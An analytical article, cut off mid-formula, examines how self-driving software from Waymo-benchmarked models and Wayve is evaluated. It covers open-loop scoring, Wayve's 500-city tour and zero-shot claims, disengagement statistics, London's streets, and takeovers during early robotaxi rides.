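Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched driving logs for rare situations using a mixture of rules and AI. The search picked out about 0.1% of one batch of 6.4 million miles, and people rejected around 70% of that. The remaining clips include animals on the road, cyclists losing control, people directing traffic at roadworks and oncoming vehicles cutting across the car's path.

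Comparing a model's path with the one that the recorded car took would be unfair, since there may be several good ways to pass an obstacle. Trained raters therefore score three possible paths for each clip from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path receives the full score s of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Outside that zone, the score falls to

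s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed, sideways or lengthways, whichever gives the larger result. The benchmark does this for the car's position after three and five seconds, takes the best match among the three paths each time and averages the two results. No clip scores below 4, even if the model turns right when every rated path turns left.

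At 5 metres per second, the allowed distances after three seconds are 0.69 metres sideways and 2.75 metres lengthways. After five seconds, they are 1.24 and 4.95 metres. Suppose that in the street with the van, raters give a 10 to the path that slows down and low scores to the other two. The slower path puts the car at 10.5 metres after three seconds and 14.5 metres after five. A model that brakes late and reaches 13 and 20 metres at those times gets 10 for the first position and 7.7 for the second, or about 8.9 overall.

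The sideways allowance is generous for a street like this. When the car tried to pass the van and the cyclist together, it was only 30 cm from the cyclist. A model could plan a path more than twice that distance to one side of a top-rated path and still get full marks, so the benchmark is better at detecting wrong decisions than near misses.

The best score among the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe was 7.99, from a model called Poutine. In *NTR*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report 8.05 for a pair of networks working together and 8.00 for one alone, the highest in their comparison. Two copies of their network that differed only in the random numbers used in training scored 8.00 and 7.94. The single network's 0.01 lead over Poutine is smaller than the 0.06 difference between those copies, so the top scores rose very little.

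The same paper's controlled comparison of training methods is more informative. The network compresses each camera image into 16 tokens, which are all the planner receives from the image. When the only training signal came from the planned path, many tokens held the same information. Li and colleagues added a second training task, which was to reconstruct hidden parts of the image's features from the tokens. With the same data and planner, the score rose from 7.71 to 8.00. This supports Mobileye's point that a driving path alone is a weak training signal, though the remedy here needed no separate modules.

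### Why a good open-loop score can mislead

An open-loop test hides how small errors compound, because the recording continues as before whatever the model plans. Suppose a model always plans to be 5 cm further left after one second than the human was. In the test, each new plan starts from the human's position, so the error never exceeds 5 cm. On the road, if the model never corrected the error, it would be a metre off course after 20 seconds.

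Open-loop tests can also give high scores to a model that uses no information about the road. Xu and colleagues at Waymo note that on nuScenes, an older set of recordings, extending the car's past movement gives strong results without camera images. AD-MLP, a model of this kind, had a driving score of 18 in the closed-loop Bench2Drive test and didn't succeed on any route.

Renz and colleagues write that there is no evidence that open-loop results carry over to closed-loop driving. Wayve's 2019 results are slightly more encouraging. Ranking the nine versions by their error on recordings gives an order fairly similar to their ranking on the street, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. But the error didn't identify the best of the top three, and it ranked the network that needed an intervention every 26 metres above one that needed one every 154. Engineers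 can use open-loop scores to help discard bad models early, but the scores are a poor way to choose between good ones.

In WOD-E2E, some models whose paths stayed close to the recorded ones had low ratings, while others whose paths were further away had high ratings. The ratings are probably the better guide, but each applies to a single five-second plan, and in the street with the van, the car and the cyclist meet after seven seconds or more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the open-loop design as a limitation and say that realistic simulation would have needed too much computing power.

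NAVSIM, another benchmark, is partway between the two. Software moves the car along its planned path and checks for problems such as collisions, while other road users move as they did in the recording. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* scored 95.3 there, slightly above the 94.8 for the path that the human driver took. Scores this close to the limit mostly show that the test has become too easy to separate good drivers, so this result doesn't establish that DriveZero drives better than a person. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, the same system scored 46.6 without any training on it. The two scales aren't comparable, but the HUGSIM score leaves much more room for improvement.

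### From published models to the London cars

Uber's London robotaxis don't use any of Wayve's published driving models. MILE and SimLingo were trained on driving by programs in the CARLA simulator, and Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo only in simulation. The London software was trained on driving by people in real traffic, with far more data. It could be much better than the published models but also have faults that they lack. The papers are good evidence that Wayve's researchers can build strong learned drivers, but they can't be used to work out how often a Mach-E running the London software would fail on the city's streets.

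GAIA is more relevant to the London cars because Wayve can use it to test its current software. But GAIA-2, as published, generates only camera images, and the London cars also have radar. Wayve would have to generate matching radar signals or test the software without them. A test without radar could understate how well the car drives, and it would miss any fault in how the software combines camera and radar data.

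More fundamentally, a generated scene can test the driver model only on what GAIA can portray. GAIA-2 learned about road users from boxes that an object detector had drawn on Wayve's recordings. If the detector often missed people on electric scooters, a tester would have poor control over them in a generated street. Rare physical events are even harder to portray. Wayve's recordings probably contain very few cyclists who hit a pothole and fall in front of the car. GAIA may therefore show the cyclist wobbling but staying upright, and the driver model would pass a test it should have failed.

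## What road tests in other cities show

Wayve also tested its software on real roads in a tour it called the AI-500 Roadshow. By June 2025 it had driven in 90 cities in 90 days, and in February 2026 it said it had driven in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan during 2025. Wayve presents the tour as proof that its software can drive in unfamiliar places.

### What counted as a city

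Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports over 10,000 hours of driving for the first 90 cities, half of it in dense urban areas. The roads ranged from highways in stormy Montana to the back streets of Yokohama. A human supervised throughout. Slides from a talk by a Wayve vice president (Fabris, 2025, *Driving Change*) call the driving "hands-off", meaning the person at the wheel didn't hold it but still had to watch the road.

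Ten thousand hours of driving over 90 cities in 90 days is an average of 111 hours per city. That would take about 14 cars driving eight hours a day, and Wayve may have had that many on tour. But if some of the hours came from cars working around its permanent bases, or from motorways between cities, the typical city got much less. Wayve doesn't say how long or how far it must drive in a city to count it. To get from 90 cities in early June to 500 by the end of the year, it had to add about two a day, twice the earlier pace.

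The list counts Chiyoda and Minato, neighbouring wards in central Tokyo, as separate cities. This is defensible because each has its own mayor and calls itself a city in English, but the same method would count Greater London as 33 cities.

Neither the article nor the slides give the number of interventions. Wayve almost certainly has this number, because it trains its models on interventions. An intervention rate for each city would be far more useful than the number of cities.

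### How new the cities were

Zero-shot transfer, in the strict sense, means using a trained model in a place that supplied none of its training data. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, such as recordings from one new city, to adapt its weights to that city.

Wayve uses "zero-shot" more loosely. For the 500 cities, it means the model drove without city-specific fine-tuning, according to Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*. A model can meet that condition even in a city that was in its original training data. Wayve had trained the touring model on data from its own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and on recordings from carmakers and other partners.

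Only 14% of the first 90 cities, about 13, were absent from the training data. Another 47% appeared only in sparse recordings from partners. Together, these groups make up about 61% of the cities, close to the 62% where Wayve's test fleet had never driven, so its cars had probably driven in the other 35 or so.

Minato is one of the 13, but Wayve's fleet had collected data elsewhere in Tokyo, so the model had already seen the same kinds of signs, markings and drivers a few streets away. Varese, in northern Italy, is a more convincing example. Wayve doesn't seem to have published the same breakdown for the full 500. If the share stayed at 14%, about 70 of them were new in the strict sense.

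Even a tour of 13 cities is good evidence that Wayve's network learned something more general than the streets of London. If it had mostly memorised London, it would have had trouble driving within minutes of arriving in Varese. A car that depends on an HD map couldn't have driven in any of the 13 cities until a team had surveyed the streets.

### From Britain to the United States and Germany

Wayve began its first road tests abroad in the Bay Area in October 2024. It published results the following March, and EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* covers them in some detail. The model first drove in America with no American training data and did much worse than in Britain. Training on 100 hours of American driving improved its performance fivefold, and another 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. Wayve collected the 500 hours in eight weeks, or about nine hours a day, which one or two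 cars could manage.

The accounts don't define performance. Distance per intervention is the most obvious measure, so the last column of the table below uses it, with an invented starting value of 5 miles. The table also assumes that the 40-fold improvement is measured from the first American drives. If it were measured from the level reached after the fivefold improvement, the total would be 200-fold.

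| Test | Local training data | Performance, first US drives = 1 | Illustration: miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US drives | None | 1 | 5 |
| US, after some training | 100 hours | 5 | 25 |
| US, after more training | 500 hours | 40 | 200 |
| First German drives | None | 3 | 15 |

EV Magazine says the model reached the British level after 500 hours, while *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) says only that it was "approaching" that level. Either way, the figures imply that when the model first arrived in America, it was at least 40 times worse there than in Britain. Its first results in Germany, before any German fine-tuning, would still be about 13 times worse than the British level. Zero-shot driving evidently worked well enough for a supervised test, but by Wayve's own numbers it was much worse than the model's driving in Britain.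 The gap may have narrowed by the time of the tour, since the touring model had data from more countries.

Wayve attributes the better start in Germany to more varied training data. That is plausible, but Germans drive on the right, as Americans do, so the model had already learned the hardest part of driving outside Britain from the American data. The software had also been in development for several more months. EV Magazine describes a comparison that partly addresses these other explanations. Models trained on British and American data together had a lower loss in every region, including Germany. But this loss presumably measures how well a model predicts recorded driving, and in Wayve's 2019 experiment such errors only roughly indicated how well a model drove on the street.

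Some of the other gains may not have been measured on the road either. Wayve tested the model on four-way stops, right turns at red lights and merging from short slip roads, and pass rates rose as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours. EV Magazine calls the method "offroad evaluation", which presumably means simulation or recordings. In a separate trial, 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle improved performance in that vehicle eightfold. That matters for London, where the companies plan to move from the Mach-Es to carmakers' own vehicles, but again nobody outside Wayve knows the starting point.

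Dickmann, an outsider, rode in a car driven by the software in Germany in December 2025. He describes no takeovers, though he mentally prepared for one several times. As the car followed another vehicle towards a zebra crossing, it slowed for a family before the crossing was fully in view. On the motorway it held its lane steadily at 120 km/h and left slightly more space than an assertive driver would. However, the route was around Wayve's test centre near Stuttgart, where its fleet had been gathering data for months. The ride therefore shows how the software drives after local training and provides little evidence about zero-shot transfer.

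### Japan

Wayve opened a test centre in Yokohama in April 2025 (James, 2025, *Wayve opens testing and development center in Yokohama, Japan*). UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the cars completed their first drives in the country on day one and that performance on an internal measure doubled within a month. Japan drives on the left, as Britain does, so a model from Britain did not have to relearn which side of the road to use.

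The trade site EVMagz adds that Japanese recordings made up 1% of the training data after that first month and 2% after three. It also lists performance gains of 275% in Japan, 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain. If these gains cover the same period, much of Japan's came from the model improving everywhere. Performance rose to 3.75 times its starting level in Japan and 2.5 times in Britain, so Japan's multiple was only 1.5 times Britain's.

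### Why California has no figures for Wayve

Companies that test autonomous cars under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) have long had to report their mileage and every disengagement, which is roughly the same as an intervention. They drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, twice as many as the year before.

Wayve is very unlikely to have any entries. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) does not include it, although its cars were already driving around the Bay Area, and neither does the October 2026 list (California DMV, 2026). The likely reason is that the reporting rule covers only Level 3 and above, where the system does all the driving while it is engaged, and Wayve (2024) announced that its American tests would focus on driver assistance. Wayve broke no rule by staying out, but it says the same AI can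 scale from driver assistance to Level 4, and the public has no official record of how often humans had to correct it.

A figure for Wayve would have been hard to interpret anyway. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) explains that companies report their own numbers and each decides what counts as a disengagement. Suppose two firms run identical software for 10,000 miles each. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 50 times, so it reports 200 miles per disengagement. The second tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over five times, so it reports 2,000.

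Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. Nuro, another of Uber's robotaxi partners, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes Uber's plans. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets, switched to a new vehicle, or told its drivers to be more careful.

The California DMV says disengagement reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) proposed replacing disengagements with more specific events, such as cars that get stuck and sudden braking. Braking would count if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. This measure is much harder to manipulate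 than a count of disengagements, which depends on how nervous the drivers are. But it would miss a car that brakes hard for a cyclist on a 25 mph street, and a lot of city driving happens on streets like that.

### Many cities or one

A tour and a taxi service put different demands on the software. If it needed an intervention once every 50 hours on average, a five-hour visit to a city would have a chance of e^(−5/50), or about 90%, of passing without one. After visiting 500 cities, Wayve could show clean drives from around 450. Twelve taxis each running the same software for ten hours a day would need two or three interventions a day between them, and with nobody at the wheel, some of those situations would end in crashes.

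Combining the hours from all the cities gives a better estimate of the average, but it can hide cities where the system does badly. Suppose 85 of the first 90 cities needed one intervention per 100 hours, the other five needed one every 5 hours, and each city got 111 hours. The overall average would be one every 49 hours, though no city had a rate close to that.

Driving the same roads repeatedly also reveals faults that a short visit can miss. If the software misjudges a particular junction once in every 200 approaches, a visiting test car that drives through once will probably make no mistake, but a taxi fleet that drives through 20 times a day will misjudge it about every ten days.

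California's new rules require this sort of depth. According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles in light vehicles before moving on from each stage of testing, and it needs a safety case to get a permit. Assuming an average of 20 mph, Wayve drove about 200,000 miles across its first 90 cities, or only about 2,200 per city.

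So the tour supports Wayve's commercial claim better than it supports the case for a driverless taxi. A carmaker selling driver assistance needs software that works tolerably well in every town its customers visit, while the customer supervises. Driving in 500 cities is a relevant test for that product, though the missing intervention rates still matter.

### Tokyo and the cities after it

Tokyo is next, with Nissan Leafs in place of the Mach-Es. *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu will run the depots and charging. In early September, News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) reported that the trial was still due to begin by the end of 2026. The same article says that Wayve has test-driven in 500 cities across 70 countries. Wayve's training data comes from those 70 countries.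 Launches in the other markets listed in the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan announcement are so far only planned.

The Tokyo pilot should produce months of paid trips on the same streets, which the tour did not. Wayve's fleet was collecting data in Tokyo more than a year before the planned launch, so the pilot won't be a zero-shot test. It will also change both the city and the car. If interventions turn out to be more common in Tokyo, Wayve will need to run both cars in one of the cities to find out whether the streets or the vehicle caused the increase.

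## Why London's streets count as a hard test

Uber's service runs Wayve's software in London all year, whereas Wayve's tour took it to hundreds of cities for short periods. The companies, reporters and safety researchers have all described London's streets as unusually difficult.

### Who calls London hard

In CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), Kendall cites London's roundabouts and says the city has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks. CBS calls the launch Uber's "biggest real-world challenge yet". Annie Duvnjak, who leads Uber's autonomous operations, accepted in GB News' *Self-driving robotaxis to begin carrying passengers on UK roads* that human drivers are better suited to some routes and weather.

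The Associated Press, in BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), describes narrow and "famously convoluted" roads. The Irish Times mentions a medieval layout, though only the centre has one. Most of the streets where two cars can't pass are in 19th- and early 20th-century suburbs, laid out before residents had cars to park.

In the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), Khastgir recalls telling a June 2026 hearing, announced in the London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs*, that "no one should simply arrive in London and deploy autonomous technology". He wants operators to learn the city's "unique operational nuances" gradually, with supervision. He also says that the data used for training and testing must reflect the people a car will meet, according to the University of Warwick. His argument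 doesn't depend on London being harder than San Francisco, since even a car that drives perfectly in Phoenix would have to learn to drive on the left.

### Cyclists and pedestrians

Official figures allow a rough check of Kendall's comparison. People made 1.40 million cycling trips a day in London in 2025, according to TfL's *Travel in London 2025 Active travel trends* (2025). TfL classifies each one-way trip by the transport used for the longest distance, so cycling to a station and catching a train counts as a rail trip. Counting every cycled stage of a journey gives 1.50 million a day. The stage count rose to 1.66 million in 2026, according to road.cc's *“World-class” cycling levels in London proving the naysayers wrong, boasts Sadiq Khan* (2026).

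TfL's *Travel in London 2025 Consolidated estimates of total travel and mode shares* (2025) reports 6.8 million walking trips a day in 2024, counting only journeys that people walked the whole way.

The San Francisco trip figures come from the *Travel Decisions Survey 2021* (2021), a phone survey of 756 Bay Area residents for SFMTA, the city's transport agency. Respondents made 24% of their trips on foot and 3% by bicycle. The agency estimates 4.38 million trips a day, which gives about 1.05 million on foot and 131,000 by bicycle. The population figure is from SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025). The densities use areas of 1,572 km² for London and 121 km² for San Francisco.

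| | London | San Francisco | London ÷ San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | just over 9 million | 828,000 | 11 |
| Cycling trips a day | 1.40 million | 131,000 | 11 |
| Walking trips a day | 6.8 million | 1.05 million | 6.5 |
| Cycling trips per km² | 890 | 1,080 | 0.8 |
| Walking trips per km² | 4,300 | 8,700 | 0.5 |

Kendall's figure is about right for the total number of cycling trips and too high for walking. But London has 11 times as many people as San Francisco, spread over 13 times the area. On average, a square kilometre of San Francisco has more walking and cycling trips than a square kilometre of London.

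The San Francisco figures are uncertain. The agency took its total from a model of travel in 2015, and residents reported five trips over two days in 2021, down from seven in 2019. If the total fell in the same proportion, London had about nine times as many walking trips, but San Francisco still had more per square kilometre. The survey also leaves out commercial trips and visitors from beyond the Bay Area, whereas TfL includes tourists and delivery couriers. Cycling counts at 14 San Francisco junctions have since risen, by around 40% between 2023 and 2025.

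A London-wide average is also a poor guide to the conditions the taxis face, because it includes quiet suburbs and some farmland. In the City of London, the historic financial district, walking, wheeling and cycling make up 78% of daytime trips and 87% at peak times, according to the City of London Corporation's *City Streets 2026 Summary Report* (2026). Kendall may have had streets like these in mind, but a fair comparison would be with downtown San Francisco.

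Cyclists are also concentrated on certain routes. TfL estimates that about a third of cycling is on its Cycleways, which make up 2.5% of the roads and paths open to cyclists. An average kilometre of Cycleway therefore carries about 20 times as much cycling as an average kilometre elsewhere. Two taxis could each drive 100 km and meet very different numbers of cyclists, so an intervention rate for the trial would be more informative if it were broken down by street.

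### Roadworks

The Mayor of London's office counts more than 160,000 "works and interventions" on the city's roads each year. Kendall would be right about the total if San Francisco had fewer than 16,000. That is possible, but London has 11 times the population, so it would normally have about 11 times as many roadworks anyway. London would have ten times as many per square kilometre only if San Francisco had about 1,200 a year, or three or four new ones a day, which is hard to believe for a city of 828,000 people.

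There is no comparable total for San Francisco. SF Public Works' *Street Use Permits* lists individual permits, but one permit can fill several rows, and a permit to use street space is not the same as a London "intervention".

Even within London, the numbers depend on what officials count. Bexley Council's *Street Works* reports more than 12,000 permit applications a year, and Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Roadworks* reports around 12,000, mainly for minor repairs. If all 33 local authorities received that many, the total would be almost 400,000, far above the Mayor's figure. Kensington and Chelsea is about a fifth of Bexley's size, so it gets roughly five times as many applications per square kilometre.

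More roadworks do not always mean more disruption. Lewisham Council's *London Borough of Lewisham Permit Scheme Evaluation* reports that works by the highway authority rose by 24% in 2024–25, while the total number of days that works of all kinds occupied the road fell by 14%. The number of days matters more for a robotaxi because it determines how often the car encounters roadworks.

### Two cars and room for one

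Suppose parked cars line both sides of a two-way street and leave 3.5 metres between them. The robotaxi and an oncoming car are each about 2 metres wide, so they can't pass each other. They are 60 metres apart, both travelling at 5 metres per second. Each could pull into a gap in the parked cars 15 metres ahead on its left.

If neither vehicle pulls in, they will meet nose to nose after six seconds and one will have to reverse. The robotaxi would reach its break after three seconds. It needs 6.25 metres to stop there with gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, so it has to decide within 1.75 seconds.

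The table gives invented costs to the robotaxi, in seconds lost.

| | Other driver pulls in | Other driver keeps coming |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi pulls in | 12 | 8 |
| Robotaxi keeps going | 0 | 45 |

If p is the probability that the other driver pulls in, keeping going costs less on average when

45(1 − p) < 12p + 8(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 0.76. Suppose half of drivers pull in here. Of those who do, 60% flash their headlights first to invite the other car through, and 10% of the drivers who keep coming also flash, as a warning. After a flash, p rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, and the robotaxi should go. Without one, p falls to 31% and it should pull in.

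If another car were close behind the robotaxi, reversing would take 90 seconds instead of 45. That would raise the threshold to 87%, and the robotaxi should then pull in even after a flash.

A map-based system's map and lidar would help here, because the map can show driveways, where people tend not to park, and lidar can measure whether the gap is long enough. The prediction module estimates p and the planner compares the options. But p depends on what the robotaxi does, as it did with the van and the cyclist. If the robotaxi slows, the other driver is more likely to come through. Two robotaxis with identical software could also both pull in, wait and then set off at the same moment, unless engineers had included a way to break the tie.

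A learned system doesn't need anyone to write down a penalty for each outcome. Wayve's network has probably seen many of these meetings with oncoming cars in London, and it can use the other car's speed, road position and headlights. But at ten images a second, a headlight flash might appear in only three images, and the network has to keep that detail when it compresses them. If the robotaxi ends up nose to nose with the other car, the network may have little relevant training, because human drivers seldom reverse far and the recordings will contain few examples.

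### Roundabouts

At a British roundabout, a driver gives way to traffic from the right and enters when there is a gap. If q vehicles pass per second at random intervals and the driver needs a gap of τ seconds, the average wait at the front of the queue is

(e^(qτ) − 1 − qτ)/q

When a vehicle passes every three seconds on average, a driver who accepts a four-second gap waits about four seconds for one, while a driver who insists on a six-second gap waits about 13. A slightly more cautious driver can therefore hold up a long queue.

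A map-based system stores a roundabout's lanes and exits, so it can work out which approaching cars might leave before they reach it. If its engineers set the required gap too large, the car will wait at the line even when it could safely enter. If the prediction module relies on an indicator that a driver left on by mistake, the car may pull out into the path of a vehicle that isn't leaving.

A learned system can pick up from human drivers how the acceptable gap at a roundabout shrinks in heavy traffic and which cars usually exit. It can also pick up bad habits, such as forcing a way in. Mini-roundabouts are even harder for a car that has to find the layout with its cameras, because some are just a painted circle that one stationary van can cover.

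### Zebra crossings and people who cross elsewhere

Zebra crossings have no traffic signals. Drivers must give way to anyone already on the crossing, and the Highway Code says they should also give way to people waiting. At 20 mph, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds, long enough for someone to walk three metres. The car therefore has to start slowing for people who have not yet reached the kerb.

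An HD map gives the position of a zebra crossing, so the planner can slow down even if a bus hides the stripes, but the map can't show whether a person standing there wants to cross or is waiting for a friend. A learned system has to work out both the crossing's position and the person's intention from its cameras. It also copies drivers who often stop for people on the crossing but drive past those waiting beside it. Wayve could give more weight to recordings of drivers who stop for people waiting.

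Pedestrians in Britain can legally cross almost anywhere except on motorways, so the term "jaywalking" doesn't apply. San Francisco differs from London less than it used to, because California stopped police from fining people for most safe crossings in 2023.

The dangerous case is someone stepping out from behind a parked van. Allowing 0.3 seconds to react and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 8.4 metres to stop from 20 mph and 2.8 metres from 10 mph. No sensor on the car can see through the van, so both designs depend on choosing a low enough speed before the person appears. In a modular stack, engineers can write a speed limit for driving beside parked vehicles, but a limit that is always safe would make the car very slow in much of London. A network trained by imitation learns that 20 mph is fine from a thousand recordings of drivers passing parked vans at that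 speed without incident, and its training data may not include the rare recording that suggests otherwise.

### Bus lanes with opening hours

Many London bus lanes operate only at certain times, listed in small lettering on roadside signs. Black cabs may use most of these lanes during those hours, but private hire cars such as Uber's generally may not.

For a map-based system, this is mostly record-keeping. The map stores the hours, and the planner compares them with the current time. The system will make mistakes if the council changes the hours and the company doesn't find out.

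A system that relies on its cameras has to read the sign. With the forward camera from the earlier example, lettering 5 cm high is three pixels tall at 30 metres and nine at 10 metres. At 20 mph, the car passes the sign about a second after the text becomes readable. The images don't show what day it is, so the network also needs the date and time as inputs. Otherwise, it might learn to enter the lane when other vehicles do, and so follow a black cab into it at 8am on a Monday. A navigation map that includes bus-lane hours would remove most of the difficulty.

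### Streets that change

London's permanent layout also changes quickly. TfL funding helped the boroughs add 400 pedestrian crossings and more than 51 km of cycle routes in a year, according to TfL's *More than 51km of new cycle routes and 400 new pedestrian crossings* (2025). The boroughs are responsible for about 95% of the streets, so a mapmaker has to get information from 33 authorities as well as TfL, or rely on its own cars to find the changes.

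Temporary road changes can end before a map update arrives. TfL charges companies for digging up the busiest roads at the busiest times, which encourages them to work at night. Highways News' *TfL unveils five-year plan to cut congestion and transform London's road network* (2026) reports that four boroughs had approval for similar schemes by January 2026 and 22 more were preparing applications. A lane might close at 10pm and reopen at 6am, and a map that updates once a day could miss the closure. A robotaxi company could learn about planned works from permit records, but not about a water main that has just burst.

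A learned system has no stored layout that could conflict with the cones, but it still has to recognise them and work out which side to pass. Its training data can also be out of date. In October 2026, half a mile of Oxford Street closed to motorists and cyclists, according to road.cc's *“Only a matter of time” until more cyclists crash into pedestrians* (2026). If Wayve's older recordings show traffic driving along it, the network has to give more weight to the barriers it detects than to years of examples. An updated navigation map would avoid the problem by routing the car another way.

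The mix of people on the road also changes. London had 43% more cycling journey stages in 2025 than in 2019, so recordings from Wayve's early years contain fewer cyclists than its taxis now meet. This illustrates Khastgir's point about representative data, and Wayve can correct for the difference by giving recent recordings more weight.

### Why London may be easier than it looks

Most of these encounters happen at low speed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs four times as much distance to brake to a stop from 40 mph as from 20 mph. In the narrow street, the worst likely outcome for the robotaxi was an awkward wait. Slow traffic is common in big cities, though. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority measured average peak speeds of 15–16 mph on San Francisco's main streets in 2025, and 12–13 mph downtown.

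Some London roads are not slow, and even those that are can be dangerous. TfL's "red routes", the main roads it runs, make up 5% of the network but carry 30% of journeys. More of them now have a 20 mph limit, yet deaths and serious injuries on them rose by 2.4% to 1,066, according to road.cc.

Difficult moments are also infrequent, so a short ride may include none, even in London. When London Assembly members took a 15-minute ride in a Wayve car in Islington, Caroline Russell found it "really quite dull", according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026).

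Wayve also has a home advantage after eight years of training on these roads. The streets don't rule out the older design that uses detailed maps, since Waymo, which uses them, is testing about 100 cars in London with human drivers, according to the Greater London Authority.

### Crowded streets and unfamiliar ones

Driving in London can test whether Wayve's software handles crowded streets. It is much less useful for testing whether the software can work in a new place, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

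Suppose the software needs one intervention per 100 km in quiet outer London and four in busy inner London, both of which it has trained on, and five in a quiet town it has never seen. In a busy city it has never seen, it would need eight if the effects of crowding and unfamiliarity add, or 20 if they multiply. Tests in London can measure only the first two rates, and outsiders could use those only if Wayve published its interventions by area.

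London also has no American-style four-way stops or right turns on red, and it seldom gets much snow. A year without incidents there would be little evidence of how well the software handles these conditions elsewhere.

London's constant changes offer a small test of transfer. A crossing that opened this morning is missing from Wayve's training data, just as it is missing from an HD map that nobody has updated. Wayve could compare how its cars behave on their first few visits to each of the year's new crossings with how they behave at similar crossings they have used for years. A large difference would suggest that the software depends heavily on knowing the streets. If the difference were small, that would be encouraging, although the surrounding roads, signs and driving habits would still be familiar.

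## What the first London rides show

Reporters and politicians began riding in Wayve's cars well before the public could. Their accounts describe how the software handled particular moments in London traffic, but they are short, and the companies arranged most of the rides.

### Before the launch

For the BBC's 2025 report *UK driverless cars coming in 2027*, Zoe Kleinman crossed central London in a car with Wayve's system, with Uber executive Andrew Macdonald beside her in the back. During a demonstration of nearly an hour for Autocar's reporter, the safety driver touched neither the steering wheel nor the pedals. The Verge's reporter, who calls London "a robotaxi's worst nightmare", found the car capable but timid in north London. The ride was not entirely smooth, but the driver never took over.

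*Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026) describes a test run for the Associated Press in February. In heavy traffic, the car avoided cyclists and people crossing the road, and navigated roadworks.

London Assembly members took a 15-minute ride in Islington in June. According to PHTM, Caroline Russell found it dull and praised the car for keeping to speed limits, leaving cyclists enough room and watching out for pedestrians. Her concerns were jobs and congestion. Russell had no product to sell, so her praise is more credible than a company's, but a 15-minute ride at 10 mph covers only two and a half miles.

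### Launch week

On 1 September, two days before the service opened, the companies showed the cars to the press in Westminster. During a demonstration for the news agency AFP, the operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Irish Times carried a New York Times reporter's account of riding past Westminster Abbey and Parliament while the driver kept his hands on his lap. An Associated Press photograph from the same day, published by Newsday (2026), shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene.

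Olivia Solon of Bloomberg rode in one of the cars on a wet morning that week. Popa quotes her description of hands "still hovering over the steering wheel". A CBS News reporter also rode in one.

Arise News' *Uber, Wayve Launch London's First Robotaxi Service* retells the most informative account, from the first British journalist to ride as a customer. After a 30-second safety briefing, the car drove through central London, past a demonstration outside Parliament and through roadworks and traffic lights. At a mini-roundabout it "correctly yielded when a cyclist waved it forward". Presumably the car had stopped for the cyclist, who then waved it on. If so, the car gave way, but the account doesn't show whether it recognised the wave as a signal to go.

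On a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an internal alarm went off and the safety driver took control. Wayve said afterwards that the driver had decided on his own to step in, and that it was confident the system would have handled the situation.

This journalist travelled as a customer, but there were so few Wayve cars on the app that getting one took luck, persistence or Uber's help with the match.

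### How far a handful of rides can go

Two of these accounts mention a takeover, two say clearly that there was none, and the others are less explicit. If the rides totalled four hours, with two takeovers, and takeovers happen at random, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one every half hour to one every 16 or 17 hours. A supervisor might therefore have to take over many times in a shift or not at all.

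Even that range is too simple a summary. The rides took place over more than a year, so they used different versions of the software. The companies could choose the route and time of day for a demonstration, and reporters are more likely to write about a takeover than about a junction where nothing happened.

The rides show that the software can drive through dense London traffic for up to an hour without help, but also that a human sometimes took over in places taxis visit every day. Launch-week reports came too early to give total trips, collisions, complaints or interventions. Judging the trial will require those totals and the number of miles driven.

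### What a collision rate includes

Those totals will still need interpreting, because a collision during a supervised ride usually requires two failures. The software has to make a dangerous mistake, and the human has to miss it or react too late. If the software makes s dangerous mistakes per million miles and the supervisor catches a share h of them, the collision rate from these mistakes is

s(1 − h)

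Suppose one company's software makes ten dangerous mistakes per million miles and its supervisors catch 95% of them. Another company's software makes one per million miles, and its supervisors catch half. If every uncaught mistake causes a collision, both fleets have 0.5 collisions per million miles. Without supervisors, the first fleet's rate would rise to ten and the second's to one.

When another driver runs into the robotaxi, the software and the supervisor may have had no way to prevent the collision. The supervisor can also cause a crash, for instance by braking hard in front of a bus when the software was about to pass an obstacle safely.

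An estimate of the software's own record therefore has to start with the collisions that happened while it was driving, and add those that the supervisors prevented. If qᵢ is the probability that intervention i prevented a collision, the estimated number prevented is

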